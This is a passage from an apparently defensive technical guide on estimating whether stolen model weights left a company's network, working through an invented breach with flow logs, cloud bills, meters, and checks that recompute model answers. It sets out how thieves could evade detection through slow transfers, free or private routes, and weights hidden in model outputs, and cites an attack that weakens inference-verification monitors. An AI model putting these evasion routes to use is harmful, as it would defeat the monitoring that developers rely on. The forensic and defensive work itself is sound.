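Computers also resend lost packets. If 1 percent of packets are resent, a 400 GB file produces about 404 GB of traffic, plus headers. Headers and resent packets both make the recorded volume larger than the stolen file, so investigators can ignore them when calculating an upper bound from logs that include headers.

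Packets that a firewall blocks can inflate the total too. Google Cloud samples outgoing packets before the firewall checks them, but its records now have a field that shows whether a flow's byte count includes traffic that the network dropped. AWS records include the bytes of rejected traffic but mark them as rejected.

#### Counting the same data twice

One upload may pass several points that each produce a record. Many private servers reach the internet through a NAT gateway, which replaces their internal addresses with its own. In AWS's example of such a connection, the outgoing data is recorded three times: leaving the server, entering the gateway and leaving the gateway. An investigator who added all three records would count a 0.4 TB upload as 1.2 TB.

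Other systems have similar overlaps. Both ends of a flow inside Google Cloud can report it, and Microsoft warns of duplicate records if its older and newer flow logs run at the same time. Investigators should choose one observation point and use it for both the total and the explained term. If they counted 0.4 TB of legitimate backups once in the total but twice in the explained term, a residual of 0.5 TB would shrink to 0.1 TB, and they could wrongly rule out even a 2-bit copy.

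The best place to record traffic is often the server's own network interface, because once a NAT gateway replaces the addresses, traffic from all the servers behind it appears to come from the same machine. AWS has extra fields for the original addresses, but its default format leaves them out. In Google's managed container clusters, even records from the server's interface usually cannot show which container sent data to the internet, because the container's address is replaced before Google makes the record.

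#### Private links

Google can record flows over private interconnects and encrypted tunnels, but only if the customer turns this on. On AWS, a company can link its network directly to another customer's, but it can't turn on flow logs for the other customer's side.

Cloud customers can connect privately to another company's service through an endpoint with an address inside their own network. The server's flow records then show a transfer to an internal address, even though the data is going to another company. Investigators therefore need a list of these endpoints, including any since deleted, before they exclude internal traffic from the total.

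#### Traffic counters

Routers and switches also keep a running total of the bytes that pass through each port. These counters do not show destinations, but they include every packet, so they are a good check on sampled flow records. If a port's counter rises by 10 TB and its flow records add up to 7 TB, either records for about 3 TB of traffic are missing or the sampled records were scaled incorrectly.

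Older counters are 32-bit and return to zero after about 4.3 GB. McCloghrie and Kastenholz (2000), in *The Interfaces Group MIB*, calculated that this takes as little as 34 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. If a monitoring system reads such a counter every five minutes, a transfer at that speed moves 37.5 GB between readings, but the counter appears to rise by only 3.1 GB. The standard requires 64-bit counters on fast ports, which would take almost five years to return to zero even at 1 terabit per second. Equipment must also keep the old counters available, so investigators should check which ones the monitoring system reads.

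A restart can also reset a counter. The standard includes a field for the time of the last reset, and investigators should discard any difference between a reading taken before that time and one taken after it.

### When a destination counts as verified

A destination address that belongs to a familiar company doesn't show that a transfer was legitimate, because a thief can also rent storage from a large cloud provider. In AWS's example of a server contacting AWS's object store, the flow record lists the destination as "S3" without identifying the bucket or account. A nightly backup to the developer's own bucket and an upload to a thief's bucket could therefore look the same.

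Investigators should verify who controls the receiving account and how much legitimate data it received. If they check only the account, they may miss a theft that went to the same provider addresses as a real backup. Suppose flow records show 6.6 TB going to a storage provider, but the developer's buckets there received only 6.2 TB after allowing for headers. The other 0.4 TB belongs in the residual until someone finds another explanation for it.

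The receiving system usually has the best evidence, such as a list of the objects that arrived or a supplier's record of the data it received. A record from the sending server is weaker because the intruder may have controlled it. An employee's statement that "we always send data there" can explain the destination but not the amount.

Investigators can't assume that all replies to customers are legitimate traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief opens fake customer accounts and receives the weights hidden in the model's normal responses.

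### The bound in the invented case

The developer first chose which machines to include: the idle server, every machine the intruder had logged in to, and every other machine that could receive data from these and send it to the internet. None of them serves customers. Their gateway records survive for days 25 to 60. The gateway made these records before replacing any addresses, so they show which machine sent each flow.

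The gateway samples 1 packet in 1,000. After scaling, the machines sent 9.4 TB in those 36 days, and the developer could explain 8.9 TB:

| Destination | Amount | How the developer verified it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own backup storage at another cloud provider | 6.2 TB | List of objects received |
| A monitoring service | 1.9 TB | The supplier's record of data received |
| A service that stores experiment results | 0.8 TB | Account records and statements from staff |
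| Total explained | 8.9 TB | |

All these amounts include packet headers. The residual is 9.4 − 8.9 = 0.5 TB, and its errors are very unequal:

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Sampling | ±0.002 TB |
| Records lost on the way to the archive | About 0.001 TB, if they were typical |
| Headers in the residual | Overstate the file data by about 0.02 TB |
| Wrongly classified traffic | ±0.1 TB |

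The developer could not settle how to classify two groups of traffic, which could move the residual by 0.1 TB in either direction, about 60 times the sampling error. It counted 0.1 TB sent to the experiment service as explained, but the only evidence for this is an employee's memory. Another 0.1 TB, counted in the residual, looks like routine reports from installed software, but no supplier has confirmed receiving them. The residual could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 TB. Unlike the sampling error, this range has no 95 percent confidence level, because it depends on the developer's judgment about which traffic is doubtful.

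Recording every packet would leave the range almost unchanged. To narrow it, the developer has to ask the two suppliers what they received.

At most 0.6 TB of unexplained data left through the gateway. This rules out some ways of sending the 312 shards that someone read on day 41, but not all of them:

| What the intruder might have sent | Size | Fits within 0.6 TB? |
|---|---|---|
| All 312 shards, unaltered | 1.56 TB | No |
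| All 312 shards, with lossless compression | 1.04 TB | No |
| All 312 shards at 8 bits per weight | 0.78 TB | No |
| All 312 shards at 4 bits per weight | 0.39 TB | Yes |
| The whole checkpoint at 4 bits per weight | 0.50 TB | Yes |
| Up to 120 unaltered shards | 0.60 TB | Yes |

The bound also limits the quality of a stolen copy. If the intruder sent all 780 billion weights from those shards, 0.6 TB allows at most 6.2 bits per weight. That is enough to store those weights with little loss in performance, so the bound does little to rule out misuse.

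The 0.5 TB residual is not evidence that a theft took place, even though it is similar in size to the 0.4 TB of deleted files and to a 4-bit copy (0.39 TB). Most companies have some traffic that nobody can explain, and a residual in this range would be unremarkable for machines that sent 9.4 TB.

#### Why the developer did not use the company's total

Investigators counted only traffic from machines the weights might have passed through, because the error grows with the total. An error of 1 percent on the 9.4 TB those machines sent is only 0.09 TB. For a company that sends out 500 TB a month, a 1 percent error on all traffic over 36 days is 6 TB, three times the size of the checkpoint. Using the whole company's traffic would have been simpler, because investigators would not have had to work out which machines to include.

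A smaller group of machines gives a tighter bound but is riskier, since one omitted machine could have relayed the whole checkpoint. Investigators should include any machine they are unsure about, unless it sends so much traffic that the residual becomes useless, in which case it needs a separate calculation.

#### How wrong the classification would have to be

Investigators can test each conclusion by calculating how much more of the explained traffic would have to be disguised theft for the conclusion to be wrong. An unaltered copy of the 312 shards is 0.96 TB larger than the upper bound. For that copy to have left the network, the developer would have to be wrong about another 11 percent of the 8.9 TB of explained traffic, which is unlikely because the recipients have confirmed most of it.

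The case against an 8-bit copy is weaker. The copy exceeds the bound by 0.18 TB, so an error of 2 percent in the explained traffic could hide it. If lossless compression shrank the copy by a further 15 percent, to 0.66 TB, an error of 0.7 percent would be enough. An undiscovered error of that size is quite possible, so the developer should rule out an 8-bit copy less confidently than an unaltered one. Both exclusions apply only to the internet gateway on days 25 to 60.

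## Checking the totals against cloud bills and provider meters

Cloud providers charge for much of the data that leaves their networks, so they measure it whether or not the customer keeps logs. Investigators can use these measurements to check their flow records, and sometimes to replace missing ones. An intruder with administrator rights can turn off a company's logging or delete its logs, but cannot easily change the provider's meter. In the invented case, the cloud bill covers all 60 days, including the 24 for which the developer has no flow records.

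### How long billing data lasts

Cost Explorer, the AWS tool for viewing charges, has 14 months of daily figures by default. Customers can also turn on up to 38 months of monthly figures (AWS, 2023). Hourly figures go back only 14 days, and only customers who have opted in get them. In the invented case, the hourly figures for day 41 would have expired around day 55, three days before the first alert.

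The Cost and Usage Report is more detailed and can list usage by the hour. AWS delivers it to the customer's own storage, where it stays until the customer deletes it. A company that never set one up can ask AWS support to fill a new report with up to 36 months of past data, according to AWS's *How and why you should move to Cost and Usage Report*. Investigators should check whether the older data is hourly.

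An intruder could still alter or delete the report files in the customer's storage, so investigators should request a new export and compare it with the stored files. The two can differ without tampering, because AWS updates the current month's figures at least once a day and may revise them for two weeks after the month ends (AWS, *Understanding export delivery*). Investigators should save a dated copy immediately and another once the figures are final.

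### What usage reports and storage metrics show

AWS lists more than 100 types of S3 usage. A few are especially useful in a theft investigation:

| What the report counts | Detail | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes from S3 to the internet | Hourly | A direct download from outside |
| Bytes from S3 to another region (a separate group of data centers) | Hourly | Copying or replication to a distant bucket |
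| Bytes from S3 to servers in the same region | Hourly | A server reading the checkpoint |
| Read requests | Hourly | A download in many small pieces |
| Objects handled by batch jobs | Hourly | A bulk copy of existing files |
| Data stored | Daily | An extra copy, even if someone has since deleted it |

The report measures stored data in gigabyte-months. A second copy of the 2.0 TB checkpoint, kept for three days, would add about 200 gigabyte-months.

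AWS's *Understand Amazon S3 data transfer costs by classifying requests with Amazon Athena* points out that the usage report adds up transfers by bucket and hour, so it cannot show who requested which object. Investigators need the storage logs for that.

S3 can also report bytes downloaded and read requests at one-minute intervals to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, but AWS charges for these measurements, so many companies will not have turned them on. AWS's *Monitoring metrics with Amazon CloudWatch* says that every customer gets daily figures for stored data at no extra cost. These figures would not show a copy that an intruder made and deleted between two readings.

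The one-minute metrics can be incomplete, and according to AWS's *Metrics and dimensions*, billing reports may include requests missing from them. The metrics also count some reads that AWS does not bill, including one for each object that someone copies within S3. If read requests rise in the metrics but not on the bill, someone may have copied objects within S3. Copying the 400 shards might add only 400 requests, though, which would be hard to notice in a busy bucket.

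### Why investigators should search for bytes instead of dollars

AWS's list prices for sending data to the internet from its main US region range from 5 to 9 cents per gigabyte, depending on the customer's monthly volume, so sending 0.5 TB costs $25 to $45. Microsoft Azure charges 8.7 cents per gigabyte for the first 10 TB after a free allowance. The highest internet rate in Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* is 23 cents per gibibyte, for transfers to mainland China, and even at that rate 0.5 TB costs only about $107.

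These amounts would not trigger an ordinary budget alarm. A company that sends out 500 TB a month would pay AWS about $29,000 at list prices, and another 0.5 TB would raise the bill by less than 0.1 percent. Some customers would pay nothing extra, because AWS and Azure both give customers 100 GB of free internet transfer a month, enough for the 73 GB of the smallest repairable copy in the invented case.

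Prices also depend on discounts and volume, so the same number of bytes can cost different amounts in different months. Investigators should therefore sort the report by quantity and include lines with no charge.

An AWS tutorial on tracing unexpected charges uses a query that keeps only lines with a cost above zero and lists the ten most expensive, so it can miss a theft that added little or nothing to the bill. In the tutorial's example, one server has 6,240 GB of billed transfers, but the three flow records shown add up to 8.4 GB, about 0.1 percent of that total. That may be enough to show how to trace a charge, but a theft investigator has to account for the rest of the transfers.

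### Stolen model access is much easier to see on a bill

Billing alarms work much better against thieves who use a company's credentials to run AI models at its expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes this kind of theft, which Google and its incident-response company Mandiant have seen at several organizations. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes their finding that in some incidents fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day. At some organizations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thieves' access.

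At 9 cents per gigabyte, $100,000 would cover sending about 1,100 TB, or 550 full copies of the hypothetical checkpoint. Running a model uses expensive processors for as long as the theft continues, but a thief has to send a file only once.

But an intruder can steal both computing time and files. Greig reports that in October 2026 intruders ran an unauthorized workload on development machines at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, and gained access to datasets and other AI-related data. If an alarm leads investigators to stolen computing time, they should also check whether the intruder could read any checkpoints.

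Mandiant also handled extortion cases in which attackers took proprietary models, according to SiliconANGLE. One group threatened to publish a healthcare company's model and drug research unless the company paid. In a case like that, the victim is more likely to learn of the theft from a ransom demand than from its cloud bill.

### What a bill can miss

The largest omission from cloud bills is free traffic. AWS does not charge for transfers from S3 to services in the same region, and AWS's *How do I identify data transfer costs in Amazon S3?* confirms that this includes transfers to another customer's account. Google Cloud does not charge for transfers from its servers to Google Drive. The usage report may still list a free transfer, but investigators should not assume this.

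AWS charges 4.5 cents for each gigabyte that a NAT gateway processes, even when the transfer itself is free. An upload to a thief's S3 bucket in the same region could therefore appear in the gateway charges, unless the company used AWS's free private connection to S3, which bypasses the gateway.

The receiving account may also pay the transfer charges. AWS's *Using Requester Pays general purpose buckets for storage transfers and usage* describes a setting that makes the person downloading a file pay for the request and the transfer, while the bucket's owner pays only for storage. Investigators should check whether any bucket that held a checkpoint had this setting during the time window, and whether someone had recently changed it.

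Searching an AWS bill for "DataTransfer-Out" would miss traffic over dedicated connections, because the names of those billing lines contain "DataXfer-Out" instead, as AWS's *Understanding data transfer charges* explains. Traffic between regions has both an outgoing line and an incoming line, so adding them would count the same traffic twice.

Large companies often divide their work among many accounts or projects. Google Cloud bills a transfer to the project that contains the sending server. If an intruder moved a checkpoint from a training project to a little-used test project and sent it out from there, the transfer to the internet would appear only on the test project's bill. Investigators therefore need the bills for every project the intruder could reach.

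Finally, the report may not identify the server responsible. AWS's *Line item details* says that the resource field is blank for data transfers, but the AWS tutorial shows server names on those lines. Investigators should check their own report before planning a search that depends on this field.

### Meters at network carriers and hosting companies

A company that runs its own data center may have no cloud bill for its outgoing traffic, but its network carrier usually measures the connection. Carriers commonly read the byte counter on each customer's port every five minutes. Like the company's own traffic counters, these readings do not show where the data went, but an intruder inside the company cannot change them.

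Investigators should ask for the carrier's readings as well as the invoice. Many carriers discard the busiest 5 percent of a month's readings, which is 36 hours in a 30-day month, and charge for the highest speed that remains. Sending 2.0 TB at 1 gigabit per second takes 4.4 hours, so the transfer might not change the invoice, but it would add 2.0 TB to the readings. Investigators should also check which direction each column measures, because data leaving the customer is incoming data for the carrier.

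Hosting companies may include a large amount of traffic in their basic price. *Cloud egress / data-transfer price comparison* (June 2026 prices) lists a 20 TB monthly allowance at the German company Hetzner. A stolen 0.5 TB copy would usually cause no extra charge there, but the host still has to measure traffic to know when a customer exceeds the allowance.

### Comparing three totals for the same hours

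Investigators can now compare the outbound bytes in the flow records, the bytes served by the object store and the transfer on the bill. They first have to make the three totals comparable:

1. Choose the same accounts and hours for all three, and convert the times to one time zone.
2. Convert the units. Google Cloud bills by the gibibyte, which is 7 percent larger than a gigabyte, and some providers use the same unit but call it a gigabyte.
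3. Find out whether each total includes packet headers.
4. Remove duplicate records, and count only the bytes the store actually sent.

A sample query in AWS's guide to data transfer costs can greatly overstate how much data was downloaded, because it adds the full size of the object to the bytes sent for every request. If someone downloaded a 5 GB shard in 597 pieces, the object sizes alone would add up to about 3 TB.

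Investigators then look for totals that are higher than known jobs can explain:

| Bytes served by the object store | Outbound flow total | Billed internet transfer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Normal | Normal | Machines inside the company read the data but did not send it out in those hours, or it left by a free or unrecorded route |
| High | Normal | High | Someone downloaded directly from the object store without passing through the company's network |
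| Normal | High | High | The data came from somewhere else, such as a server's local cache |
| Normal | Normal | High | Flow records are missing, or the bill covers machines that the flow logs do not |
| Normal or high | High | Normal | The flow records contain duplicates, the transfer was free or used a private link, another account paid, or the bill is not final |

Reading and sending can happen days apart, so investigators should compare totals for each hour and for the whole window. Small differences are normal. If someone cancels a download, for example, AWS may bill for data it sent but the recipient never received. If all three totals agree, that is good evidence that the measurements aren't missing a large transfer, but it cannot show whether the traffic was legitimate.

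### What the bill adds in the invented case

All the machines in the developer's flow calculation belong to one cloud account, which does not serve customers. The provider bills for data sent to the internet, including packet headers and any direct downloads from the object store.

The bill for days 25 to 60 lists 8,850 "gigabytes", but the unit is actually gibibytes, so the total is 9.5 TB. The flow records also add up to 9.5 TB, of which 9.4 TB came from the machines the intruder could have used and 0.1 TB from other machines in the account. This agreement makes a large gap in the flow records unlikely. An investigator who read the bill's figure as decimal gigabytes would have thought about 0.65 TB was missing from the bill, which is more than the entire residual.

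The hourly figures for day 41 match the first pattern in the table. The object store served 1.56 TB more to servers in the region than known jobs required, which confirms the read in the audit trail. But the whole account sent only 70 GB to the internet during the six hours when the 0.4 TB of files existed. A 4-bit copy of the 312 shards would be 390 GB, so it did not leave by the billed internet route before someone deleted the files. The intruder could still have moved it to another machine and sent it later.

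The bill is most useful for days 1 to 24, when the account sent 6.2 TB to the internet. Records kept by the backup provider and the monitoring service show that they received 5.4 TB of this, including headers. That leaves at most 0.8 TB unexplained, so the unaltered 2.0 TB checkpoint could not have left over the internet on those days. The bill does not cover free copies to another customer's account in the same region, and the audit trail that would show them is gone.

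The developer also obtained the partner's meter readings for the private link. Over all 60 days, 3.0 TB crossed the link toward the partner, whose list of received files accounts for 2.9 TB:

| Route and days | Measured | Most that could be unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, days 1–24 | 6.2 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Internet, days 25–60 | 9.4 TB from machines the intruder could have used | 0.6 TB |
| Private link, days 1–60 | 3.0 TB | 0.1 TB |
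| Total | | 1.5 TB |

Investigators must add these limits together because a thief could have sent different shards at different times or by different routes. The total still rules out the unaltered 2.0 TB checkpoint on these two routes. It only narrowly rules out the 312 unaltered shards, at 1.56 TB, so a small error in the explained traffic could reverse that conclusion. A losslessly compressed copy of the whole checkpoint, at 1.34 TB, would fit within the total, but only if nearly all the unexplained traffic were stolen weights. The developer can therefore say that no exact copy left through the internet gateway on days 25 to 60, but can't rule one out for the full 60 days.

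## Transfers that are slow or hidden in ordinary traffic

Nobody at the invented developer noticed a large upload, but a thief could have sent a copy too slowly to attract attention. If the whole 0.5 TB residual from days 25 to 60 were one steady transfer, it would average 14 GB a day, or about 1.3 megabits per second, compared with the average of 24 megabits per second sent by the machines in the developer's calculation.

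A slow transfer of 0.5 TB over 36 days would not trigger an alarm set to go off when a machine sends more than 100 megabits per second for five minutes. The machine's total outbound traffic over those 36 days would still include the full 0.5 TB.

### Adding up traffic in several ways

*Malicious Overtones* (2019) argues that slow theft offers no clear trigger for an alarm. Its detector learns how many bytes each machine normally sends and receives, and looks for unusual patterns lasting up to several weeks. A detector that covers a shorter period can miss them. The one in *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) combines 24 readings taken 15 minutes apart, so it covers six hours. Six hours is long enough for the paper's example, the theft of ten credit card numbers, but stealing a checkpoint could take months.

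Investigators don't know how a thief divided the traffic, so they need several sums over the whole time window:

| How the thief might divide 0.5 TB | Sum that reveals it | What investigators would see |
|---|---|---|
| One machine sends 5 GB to each of 100 destinations | By machine | 0.5 TB of unexplained traffic from one machine |
| 50 machines each send 10 GB to one destination | By destination | 0.5 TB arriving at one unfamiliar address |
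| Many machines and destinations, but one stolen credential | By identity | 0.5 TB requested by one account |
| Many machines, destinations and credentials | All of them together | A 0.5 TB residual with no obvious source |

Flow records contain no account names, so the total for each identity has to come from storage or application logs. Monthly totals can split a transfer between two months. If half of the 36 days fell in each, each month would show only 0.25 TB.

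Traffic totals are easier to interpret when they cover a single machine and destination. For example, 14 GB a day stands out when a machine sends it to an address it has never contacted before, but is hard to see in the combined traffic of every machine.

### When normal variation hides the transfer

Suppose the developer looks for the transfer by comparing traffic with that of a normal period. The machines send 261 GB on an average day, and the daily total might have a standard deviation of 50 GB. An extra 14 GB would then be only about 0.3 standard deviations, far too little to notice.

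Over 36 days the extra traffic adds up to 500 GB. Random ups and downs partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only by the square root of 36, to 300 GB. The theft now amounts to 1.7 standard deviations, but a rise that large would still happen by chance about one time in 20. If the days vary independently:

size of the signal in standard deviations = total stolen ÷ (daily standard deviation × √number of days)

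If the thief had sent the same 0.5 TB in one day, the signal would have been 10 standard deviations. Summing traffic over a longer period therefore recovers some of the signal that a daily alarm misses, but a slow transfer is still harder to detect than a fast one. Growth in legitimate traffic is an even bigger problem, since a 5 percent increase would add 0.47 TB, almost as much as the residual.

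The baseline period may also include the theft. In the invented case, the cloud bill shows an average of 258 GB a day for days 1 to 24 and 264 GB for days 25 to 60. The intruder had access in both periods, and a transfer that ran throughout would have raised both averages, so their similarity doesn't rule out a theft. A clean baseline has to come from before day 1.

Subtracting the traffic recipients have confirmed avoids most of these difficulties, because it uses the actual legitimate volume instead of a forecast. In the invented case, doubtful traffic could change the residual by 0.1 TB, which is a third of the standard deviation in the baseline comparison.

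### How long it takes to send a model through its own answers

Brown and colleagues estimate how long a thief would need to send the weights hidden in a model's answers to customers:

T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

- T is the time in days.
- M is the size of the original model in bits.
- c is the size of the compressed copy as a fraction of the original.
- E is the number of bits that the service sends each user per day.
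- N is the number of accounts the thief controls.
- s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which takes up 3.6 TB, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. In the text-only version, each user receives ten pages a day (240,000 bits), the thief controls 200,000 accounts, and a tenth of the bits can carry hidden data. That gives the thief 600 MB a day. If the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.999 to the power T:

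| Copy | Data to send | Time | Chance of escaping notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 3.6 TB | 6,000 days | 0.2% |
| 4 bits per parameter (c = 1/4) | 900 GB | 1,500 days | 22% |
| 2 bits per parameter (c = 1/8) | 450 GB | 750 days | 47% |
| 0.5 bits per parameter (c = 1/32) | 113 GB | 188 days | 83% |

Brown and colleagues use c = 1/32 for their compressed copy, slightly smaller than the smallest copy they tested for usefulness. That tested copy came from a far smaller model. At 2 bits per parameter, where the evidence for large models is better, the theft takes two years and has about an even chance of succeeding.

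The assumption that users receive only text matters even more. If each user also receives one image a day, the thief can send 31 GB a day and finish sending the smallest copy in the table in under four days. This applies only if the images pass through the server that holds the weights. Brown and colleagues point out that a company could keep the language model away from the machines that send finished images and audio to users, which would limit the thief to the volume of the model's output.

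### Testing the assumptions

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the daily chance of detection is the same at any transfer speed. The total risk then depends only on the number of days, so in the model, the thief always does best by sending data as fast as possible. Real thieves slow down because a fast transfer is easier to notice, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out.

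If the daily risk is instead proportional to the amount sent, halving the speed halves that risk but doubles the number of days, so the overall chance of escape hardly changes. Sending more slowly helps the thief if the risk rises faster than the volume, as it does with a fixed-threshold alarm, but hurts if much of the risk is unrelated to volume, such as the chance that an engineer reinstalls the server or revokes the stolen credential.

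The 0.1 percent figure is an assumption, and it implies that detection would take 1,000 days on average. If the daily chance of detection were 1 percent, the chance of escaping notice for 188 days would fall from 83 to 15 percent. But multiplying daily chances assumes that each day's chance is independent, and a monitoring system that cannot detect the hidden data on day 1 probably won't detect it on day 100 either.

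The 200,000 accounts are 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users. Recent distillation campaigns, in which companies used fake accounts to collect another model's answers and train their own models on them, provide some evidence of how many accounts an attacker can run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across three campaigns. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 at once. With 20,000 accounts instead of 200,000, the 188-day theft would take more than five years.

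But counting accounts can be misleading, because some are much busier than others. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* describes a campaign, attributed by Anthropic to Alibaba, in which just over 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. If each answer was about a page long, those accounts received as much text as 300,000 average users in the model. The assumed volume is therefore achievable, though Anthropic did find these accounts.

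Investigators should add up the output that related accounts received across all services. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies running these campaigns spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one would detect them.

### Checking answers by recomputing them

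A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. To repeat those choices and check the original server's answers, a trusted server needs the same seed, model, prompt and settings.

Even then, honest servers may produce different tokens, because they can add rounded numbers in a different order, and the tiny difference that results can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token given this noise. A thief who does not want to risk detection can choose only among the plausible tokens, and so can hide nothing where only one is plausible and at most one bit where two are.

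In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, only about 2 percent of tokens had more than one plausible choice. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their check cut the information a thief could send undetected to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum, slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that an active adversary could reduce this slowdown to a factor of between 60 and 118.

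Brown and colleagues already assume in their 188-day estimate that the thief uses only a tenth of the bits, so the factor of 200 does not apply to it directly. In the same units, the check would slow their thief by a factor of about 45, and the theft would take more than 20 years.

The verification paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 0.01 (1 percent), while the main text gives 0.01 percent, which is 100 times lower. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If errors are independent, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token at the lower rate, and almost all would at 1 percent. Either way, a developer with millions of customers cannot treat every flagged token as a theft.

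### Combining evidence from many answers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this problem with a test that accumulates evidence over many answers. It counts answers in which at least one token differs from the recomputed one. It separately counts differences where the trusted server's top-ranked token was well ahead of the second, since these are harder to explain by rounding.

The developer first measures how often each kind of difference occurs in honest answers. The test starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every answer. The score rises if suspicious differences keep occurring more often than expected, and the alarm goes off at 200. The chance that honest traffic ever causes an alarm is at most 1 percent, however long monitoring continues, whereas an ordinary test repeated after every answer would eventually raise a false alarm. Half of that 1 percent covers the possibility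 that the initial measurements were wrong.

The researchers tried the test on a simple attack and on a stealthier one that imitates honest errors. For each, they made 1,000 sequences of 250 answers by resampling a fixed set:

| Model | Honest tokens that differed | Honest answers with a difference | Median answers before detecting the simple attack | Sequences with the stealthier attack detected, at its highest rate |
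|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 14 | 0% |

The test raised no false alarms on honest answers. Against the stealthier attack on Qwen3-32B, it took a median of 30 answers to raise an alarm at the highest rate and 85 at about half that rate.

Detection varied because some models produced more honest differences than others. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, these differences were three to four times as common, including the ones that are hard to explain by rounding, so the attack was harder to distinguish from them. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which small rounding differences may send text to different experts. But four models running on different software are too few to show that this design is the cause.

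For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried raising an alarm at the first token the earlier check classified as dangerous. This missed the simple attack every time and raised false alarms on nearly every honest sequence. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this use of their check and had left open how to combine results from many tokens.

The attacks that escaped detection were too slow to steal a large model. The stealthier attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B hid at most 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service that outputs a billion tokens a day would leak less than 4 MB a day, and stealing a 73 GB copy would take more than 50 years.

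### What saved answers can show after a breach

If the developer saved the prompts, answers, seeds and settings, investigators can run these checks after the breach. An excess of suspicious differences would show that a server had altered its answers, and the records would show which accounts received the altered answers and when. This would not prove that the answers contained hidden model weights, because a thief might have been sending customer prompts instead, or a software fault might have changed the tokens.

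The records have to be made by a server outside the intruder's control. Otherwise the intruder could have saved the unaltered answer while sending the customer an altered one. The seeds also have to come from a source the intruder could not influence.

Investigators can recheck a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. In Brown and colleagues' model, where the thief has 0.2 percent of users, the sample would need about 2,300. Both samples would need to be larger in practice, because investigators may not recognize an altered answer when they recheck it. Rechecking an answer also takes less computing than producing it, because a server can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token.

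Grouping the answers by account or server keeps a few altered ones from being lost among millions of unaltered ones. But the 1 percent guarantee on false alarms covers only one group. Investigators who test 1,000 servers separately could expect up to 10 false alarms, so they need a higher threshold for each server.

They also need answers that haven't been tampered with for comparison, from the same model, hardware and software and a similar mix of prompts. In the invented case, every saved answer dates from when the intruder had access, so the developer would have to rebuild a server from trusted software and generate new ones.

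The invented developer did not save its seeds, so it cannot run either check. It can still calculate an upper limit on how much data left this way, because customer invoices record the number of tokens for all 60 days. Its model sent out about 1 billion tokens a day, or 4 GB of text, for a total of 240 GB. If the thief controlled every account and a tenth of this text could carry hidden data, the limit is 24 GB. That is about a third of the 73 GB needed for the smallest repairable copy, but the tenth is an assumption about how much hidden data text can carry and still read naturally. Adding the 24 GB raises the limit for all routes from 1.5 TB to about 1.52 TB.

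### What a thief gains and loses by going slowly

A slow transfer avoids speed alarms and is harder to distinguish from normal variation, but the thief needs access to the weights for as long as it runs. The thief must keep a copy inside the company, read the checkpoint repeatedly, or retain control of a server that has it loaded. In the invented case, the 0.4 TB of files existed for only six hours, so they could not have been the source of a transfer lasting weeks unless the intruder moved them to another machine.

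The developer may also replace the model before the transfer finishes, leaving the thief with pieces of two versions. Brown and colleagues tested doing this deliberately as a defense, with the developer regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behavior. An attacker could undo the rearrangement fairly easily for a single layer, but recovering a whole model this way was much harder.

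Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a model may no longer be valuable by the end of a theft that takes months or years. This argument is stronger when the thief is a commercial rival than when the thief wants a model without safeguards, since an old model can still cause as much harm as it could when it was new.

Short log retention reduces the defender's advantage. With 35 days of logs, investigators who discovered a 188-day transfer on its last day would see at most 19 percent of it. For the 113 GB copy, that is 21 GB, which looks too small to be a model. Developers can avoid this by keeping daily totals for each machine and destination after they delete the detailed records. A year of totals for 1,000 machines with 100 destinations each, at 50 bytes per total, takes up less than 2 GB.

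## Working out which checkpoint was taken

The traffic records in the invented case limit how much data could have left, but more than one model fits within that limit. Suppose the developer also has an older model with 250 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each in 100 shards of 5 GB. A full-size copy of that model and a 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model each take up 0.5 TB. The unexplained 0.5 TB from days 25 to 60 could be either of these copies, a smaller copy of something else mixed with harmless traffic, or no model at all.

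Investigators already have a list of every copy the intruder could have reached. They compare each checkpoint on it with whatever records survive.

### Names, hashes, sizes and dates

The table lists the evidence roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Object names and versions in read logs | The file that the store sent | Shows a read, not a departure, and the version is often blank |
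| Hashes of staged files | The exact contents | Any change to the file, including compression, changes the hash |
| Sequence of shard sizes | The model's design and how the developer split it | Successive checkpoints of one training run have the same sequence |
| Total volume | Models too large to have left | A compressed large model can match an uncompressed small one |
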